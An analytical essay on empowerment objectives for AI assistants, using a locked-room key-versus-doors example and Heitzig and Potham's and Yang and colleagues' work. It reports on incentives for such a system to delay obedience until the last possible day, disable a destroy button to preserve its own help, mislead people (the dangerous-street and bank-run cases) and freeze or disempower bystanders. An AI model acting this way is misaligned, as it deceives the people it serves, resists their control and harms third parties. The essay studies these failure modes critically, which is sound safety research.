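An AI system that maximises a total brings about whichever situation scores higher, so a flaw in the total changes what people get. Suppose a system can either put one single-use key where all ten people in the locked room can reach it, or give four of them a private door each and the other six nothing.

### One key or four doors

The plain sum is 10 bits with the key and 4 with the doors, so a system that maximises it supplies the key, although the key can free only one person and the doors can free four.

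The joint total is higher for the doors, which allow $2^4$ = 16 joint outcomes, or 4 bits, compared with 3.46 bits for the key. Dividing the joint total into individual shares would not change this ranking. Counting only guaranteed options also puts the doors ahead, by 4 bits to 0.

With Heitzig and Potham's group figure $P$, the choice depends on how often other people try for the key. Let $C$ be the chance that a person who tries for it gets it. Everyone can also be sure of staying, so with $\zeta = 2$ each person has $\log_2(1 + C^2)$ bits. With $\xi = 1$, a person with $I$ bits adds $2^{-I}$ to the sum inside the formula for $P$, which here is $1/(1 + C^2)$. For ten people,

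$$P_{\text{key}} = -\log_2 \frac{10}{1 + C^2}$$

A person with a private door has 1 bit and adds 1/2, and a person without one has 0 bits and adds 1:

$$P_{\text{doors}} = -\log_2\left(4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 6 \times 1\right) = -\log_2 8 = -3.00$$

If the others each try half the time, $C$ is 0.20 and $P_{\text{key}}$ is $-\log_2 9.62$, or −3.27, so the system installs the doors. If they each try one time in ten, $C$ is 0.65 and $P_{\text{key}}$ is $-\log_2 7.02$, or −2.81, so it supplies the key. The two options are equal when $C$ is 0.5, where the others each try about 17% of the time.

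This switch roughly follows which option would let more people out. If each person wants to leave with probability 1/2, two leave through the doors on average, but only one can leave with the key. If each wants to leave with probability 1/10, an average of 0.4 people leave through the doors, because those who want to go usually have no door, while somebody uses the key 65% of the time. The averages are equal at about 23%, but the system switches at 17%. Between those rates it would install the doors even though the key would free more people on average, because squaring $C$ makes an unreliable exit count for less.

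Heitzig and Potham want the system to maximise softly, which means choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always, in case their measure misses something important about power. Suppose this is the system's only decision, the remaining parameters equal 1, and it maximises as strongly as the robot in their 2025 simulation. If the others try half the time, it would install the doors about seven times in ten. If it applied the same rule to the plain sum, it would choose the key except about once in a billion times, because the key scores 6 bits higher.

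### Turning secure holdings into contests

If four people each have a private door, the system can raise the plain sum from 4 bits to 10 by bricking up the doors and putting out one key. Each person loses an exit that none of the others could have taken from them, and the group is left with one exit instead of four.

The same arithmetic applies to other things reserved for one person. If Ann has something that gives her 1 bit, and the system opens it to $n$ people on a first-come basis, the plain sum rises by $n - 1$ bits. A system that maximised this sum would have a reason to abolish reserved appointments and assigned parking spaces. It would also leave Ann and Ben's water tank open to both of them, which gives a total of 6.92 bits, instead of reserving 5 units for each, which gives 5.17.

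Pooling is not always a loss, however. Four shared keys can free as many people as four private doors, and they give the other six people a chance:

| Way out for the ten people | Plain sum (bits) | Joint figure (bits) | Guaranteed total (bits) | $P$ if others try half the time | $P$ if others try one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | 10 | 3.46 | 0 | −3.27 | −2.81 |
| Four private doors | 4 | 4 | 4 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
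| Four shared keys | 10 | 8.59 | 0 | −2.67 | −2.32 |

A system that maximised the joint figure, or $P$ at either level of demand, would replace the four doors with four shared keys. But if everyone always tried to leave, each person's chance with four keys would be 0.4 and $P$ would be −3.11, so the doors would score higher. The plain sum is 10 bits with either one shared key or four, so a system that maximised it would have no reason to supply a second key.

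Heitzig and Potham's formula can also give too much weight to options that one person holds securely. Suppose the choice is between one shared key and one private door for Ann, and the others try to use the key half the time. The door gives a $P$ of −3.25 and the key −3.27, so the system would give Ann the only exit instead of letting ten people compete for it. That is surprising for a formula meant to protect people with little power. Raising $\xi$ to 2 strengthens that protection, but only makes the two scores almost equal. The joint figure is clearly higher for the key, at 3.46 bits against 1 for the door.

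### Keeping options unused

The total drops when Ann leaves with the only key, even if we count what she could do outside. Suppose a person in the street could do any of 1,024 things. Each of the ten prisoners could stay, or leave and do one of those things, which gives 1,025 outcomes, or about 10 bits. The plain sum is 100 bits. After Ann leaves, she has 10 bits and the other nine have none, so the sum is 10. If everyone had a private door, her leaving would lower the sum by only about 0.001 bits.

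The system therefore has a strong reason to stop anyone from using the shared key. Locking the key away would reduce everyone's score to 0, but the system could discourage the prisoners from leaving by telling them that the street is dangerous or by making the room so comfortable that nobody wants to go. This would not lower the total, because empowerment does not depend on what people want.

Klyubin and colleagues treated empowerment as a stand-in for how well prepared an animal or robot is. Keeping options open makes more sense for that purpose, because an animal that keeps an option open can use it later. But the ten prisoners can never all use their options to leave, however long the system preserves them.

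The joint figure creates a weaker form of the same incentive. Before anyone leaves, the group has 10,241 joint outcomes, or 13.3 bits. After Ann leaves, it has 10 bits, a loss of a quarter, compared with nine tenths for the plain sum.

### Delay and obedience

Heitzig and Potham expect their system to delay irreversible choices but eventually carry them out. Obeying an irreversible order ends a person's ability to change their mind, so waiting preserves that ability for longer. But if the system never obeyed, people would lose the power to attain goals that need its help, which it was supposed to preserve.

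In one case they work out mathematically, a person wants the system to do either A or B but gives the wrong order one time in ten. The system decides in advance how many matching orders in a row it will require. If it requires one, it does the wrong thing 10% of the time. If it requires two, both orders are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. The other 18% of the time they conflict and the person starts again. With these restarts, the person eventually gets the right result 98.8% of the time.

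Each order also takes time, and the person discounts later success by 1% per step. After that discount, the chance of attaining the goal is 0.89 with one order, 0.96 with two and slightly less with three, so the system asks for confirmation once. As the error rate increases, the number of orders the system requires rises and then falls. By the same formula, it would require three orders from someone who errs 30% of the time but only one from someone who errs 49% of the time, because further rounds would mostly produce more conflicts.

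This result supports eventual obedience less strongly than it may seem. The system has already committed to obeying once it gets the required orders, so the mathematics determines only how often it asks. The example also assumes that the system cares only about the person's present power, so it has no reason to keep a decision open. And because only one person is involved, obeying takes nothing away from anyone else.

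The locked room shows what can happen without those assumptions. Suppose the system holds the key, which works until day 30, and will draw lots if several prisoners ask for it. Each prisoner might have any of 1,024 goals outside or the goal of staying. Nearly everyone would ask for the key, and each would have about a one-in-ten chance of reaching any given goal outside. That gives each prisoner about 3.5 bits and the group a $P$ of 0.17. Once Ann leaves, the other nine have 0 bits and $P$ falls to −3.17.

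On day 30 the system hands over the key, because refusing would leave $P$ at −3.32. On day 29 it scores higher by waiting, which adds another day at about 0.17 before the fall. The same reasoning applies on every earlier day. A patient system that always took the highest-scoring action would therefore obey only on the last possible day. People's impatience reduces the value of waiting, but a discount of 1% a day is too small to change the result.

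Heitzig and Potham also predict that the system would make binding promises, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. They prove that, with one perfectly rational person, promising what it would have done anyway is at least as good for the system as promising nothing. Such a promise would tell the prisoners when to expect the key, but they would not get it any sooner.

Heitzig and Potham predict that the system would refuse to offer an option that would end its own help, instead of delaying it. In their example, a pause button and a destroy button each add 1 bit to what a person can do. The system would usually enable the pause button and disable the destroy button, because once destroyed it could never help again. In a numerical version, the person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system then enables the pause button only if it expects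 the person to press it on fewer than about one in eleven occasions, so a system that values people's options may still remove one because someone might use it.

### Splitting resources

Heitzig and Potham say their system would usually divide resources equally. Suppose it has 10 units to share between Ann and Ben, and each unit gives its holder 1 bit. The plain sum is 10 bits however the system divides them, so maximising it would not favour an equal split. With $\xi = 1$, $P$ is 4 for an equal split and about 0 if one person gets everything.

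Maximising $P$ still leads to an equal split when larger holdings are worth disproportionately more, except when a resource does almost nothing in small amounts. Suppose $m$ units give $m^2/10$ bits. $P$ is then 1.5 for an equal split and about 0 if one person gets everything. The plain sum is 5 bits for an equal split and 10 if one person gets everything, so a system maximising the sum would give everything to one person. But if ten pills cure an illness and five do not, $P$ is higher when one person gets all ten.

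A similar choice could arise in Shah and colleagues' linked pendulums, where a strong agent that holds down a weak one generally has more empowerment than either has when both are upright. If the scores were 5 and 0 bits when the strong agent dominates and 2 bits each when both are upright, the plain sum would favour domination, while $P$ would favour keeping both upright.

Heitzig and Potham offer the equal split as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis. The hypothesis assumes that each person's power depends only on their own share, but the problem in the locked room comes entirely from people's ability to influence one another's power. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate this ability, and they call for game theory and empirical work on it.

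Heitzig and Potham warn that the system might mislead people about one another when accurate beliefs would make everybody's goals harder to attain. To prevent a bank run, for example, it might assure depositors that nobody else is withdrawing money, even if some people are. They suggest penalising the system for differences between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system predicts.

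The simulation in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper does not test any of these predictions about groups, because it has only one person. In all five training runs, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way so that the person could pass.

### Helping one of two people

Yang and colleagues did include a second person, a bystander, in their set of simulated worlds, Disempower-Grid. The user and the bystander each head for their own goal, and the assistant can move boxes that block their way. One layout has a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time.

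In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, Yang and colleagues trained the user and the bystander alongside an assistant that moved at random. They then fixed the two people's behaviour and trained the assistant to help the user, with four objectives, none of which required it to know what the user wanted. One was the user's empowerment. Another was a faster substitute from Du and colleagues, which measures how widely a person's simulated end positions spread out.

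Yang and colleagues counted a bystander as disempowered if the user's empowerment rose during the assistant's training while the bystander's fell. They tried 110 layouts with different positions for a goal and for the key a person had to collect before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them.

According to the main text, an assistant trained on the equally weighted sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. An appendix to the first version reverses the split, with gains in 51 layouts and none in 55, so the safest reading is that about half the bystanders gained. Where bystanders gained, their empowerment ended only about 2% above its level with an assistant that acted at random.

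Compared with an assistant that served only the user, the new assistant significantly lowered the user's reward, which came from reaching goals, and significantly raised the bystander's. Yang and colleagues point out that nobody can say what the right weights are. They also doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what actions each of them could take.

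#### Including the bystander is not correcting the sum

Yang and colleagues call this objective "joint empowerment", but it is a sum of two individual terms, unlike van der Heiden and colleagues' measure of the same name. Using it therefore tests whether including the bystander helps, but not whether correcting for incompatible options does.

To estimate each term, their algorithm simulates many three-step runs for each first step that a person could take, with everyone else moving at random. It then calculates how much information the person's final position gives about the first step. In the hallway, Ann's score therefore already allows for the chance that Ben is in the way. Ann's and Ben's scores each treat the other person as noise and use the same random behaviour, so by the ordering proved earlier their sum cannot exceed the information that the two people's first steps carry together.

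An assistant trained on a total that assumes everybody else sits still, like the 10-bit total for the locked room, might behave quite differently. The experiment neither confirms nor rules out the incentives to create contests and keep options unused.

#### Later results

A revised version of the paper drops the emphasis on variations of one layout and uses 400 randomly generated ones, 100 for each set of assistant abilities. It compares an assistant that raises the user's empowerment with one that infers the user's goal and pursues it. These are the proportions of layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random:

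| What the assistant can do | Raising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rates for the empowerment objective are well below the earlier figure of 106 in 110, which probably reflects that family of layouts more than shared spaces in general. The rates for the two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows.

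Freezing produced the largest difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant maximising empowerment had less reason to do this, because its calculation already included random movement by the bystander. The assumptions about other people built into a measure can therefore affect how a system treats them, even when it is helping only one person.

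In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, and the assistant left the box there. An objective that included the bystander would at least have given the assistant a reason to move it.

The revised paper also proves a general condition for this kind of harm. It considers actions that raise the user's empowerment, now and later, but lower the bystander's. Suppose the assistant takes three more of these actions than a reference assistant would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. If everything else it does raises the bystander's empowerment by at most 0.5 bits, the bystander must lose overall. This result is mostly bookkeeping, but it shows that a layout which permits harmful actions does not cause a loss unless the assistant chooses those actions often enough.

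Counting only compatible options would still leave a further problem. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves that an assistant maximising one person's empowerment can choose controls that don't let the person attain any of their possible goals. For example, the system could give each prisoner a panel of twenty lights instead of a private door. Ten panels provide 200 bits, compared with 10 bits for ten doors. Every pattern of lights can occur, so the plain sum and the joint figure agree, and a system maximising either would install the panels and leave everyone locked in.

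Goal-attainment power avoids this if the list of goals includes leaving but not patterns of lights. But the paper warns that a system maximising that kind of measure could manipulate the list, and it does not endorse any of the measures it studies as a safe objective on its own. Its proofs cover one person, and it leaves open the case of several people with different private goals.
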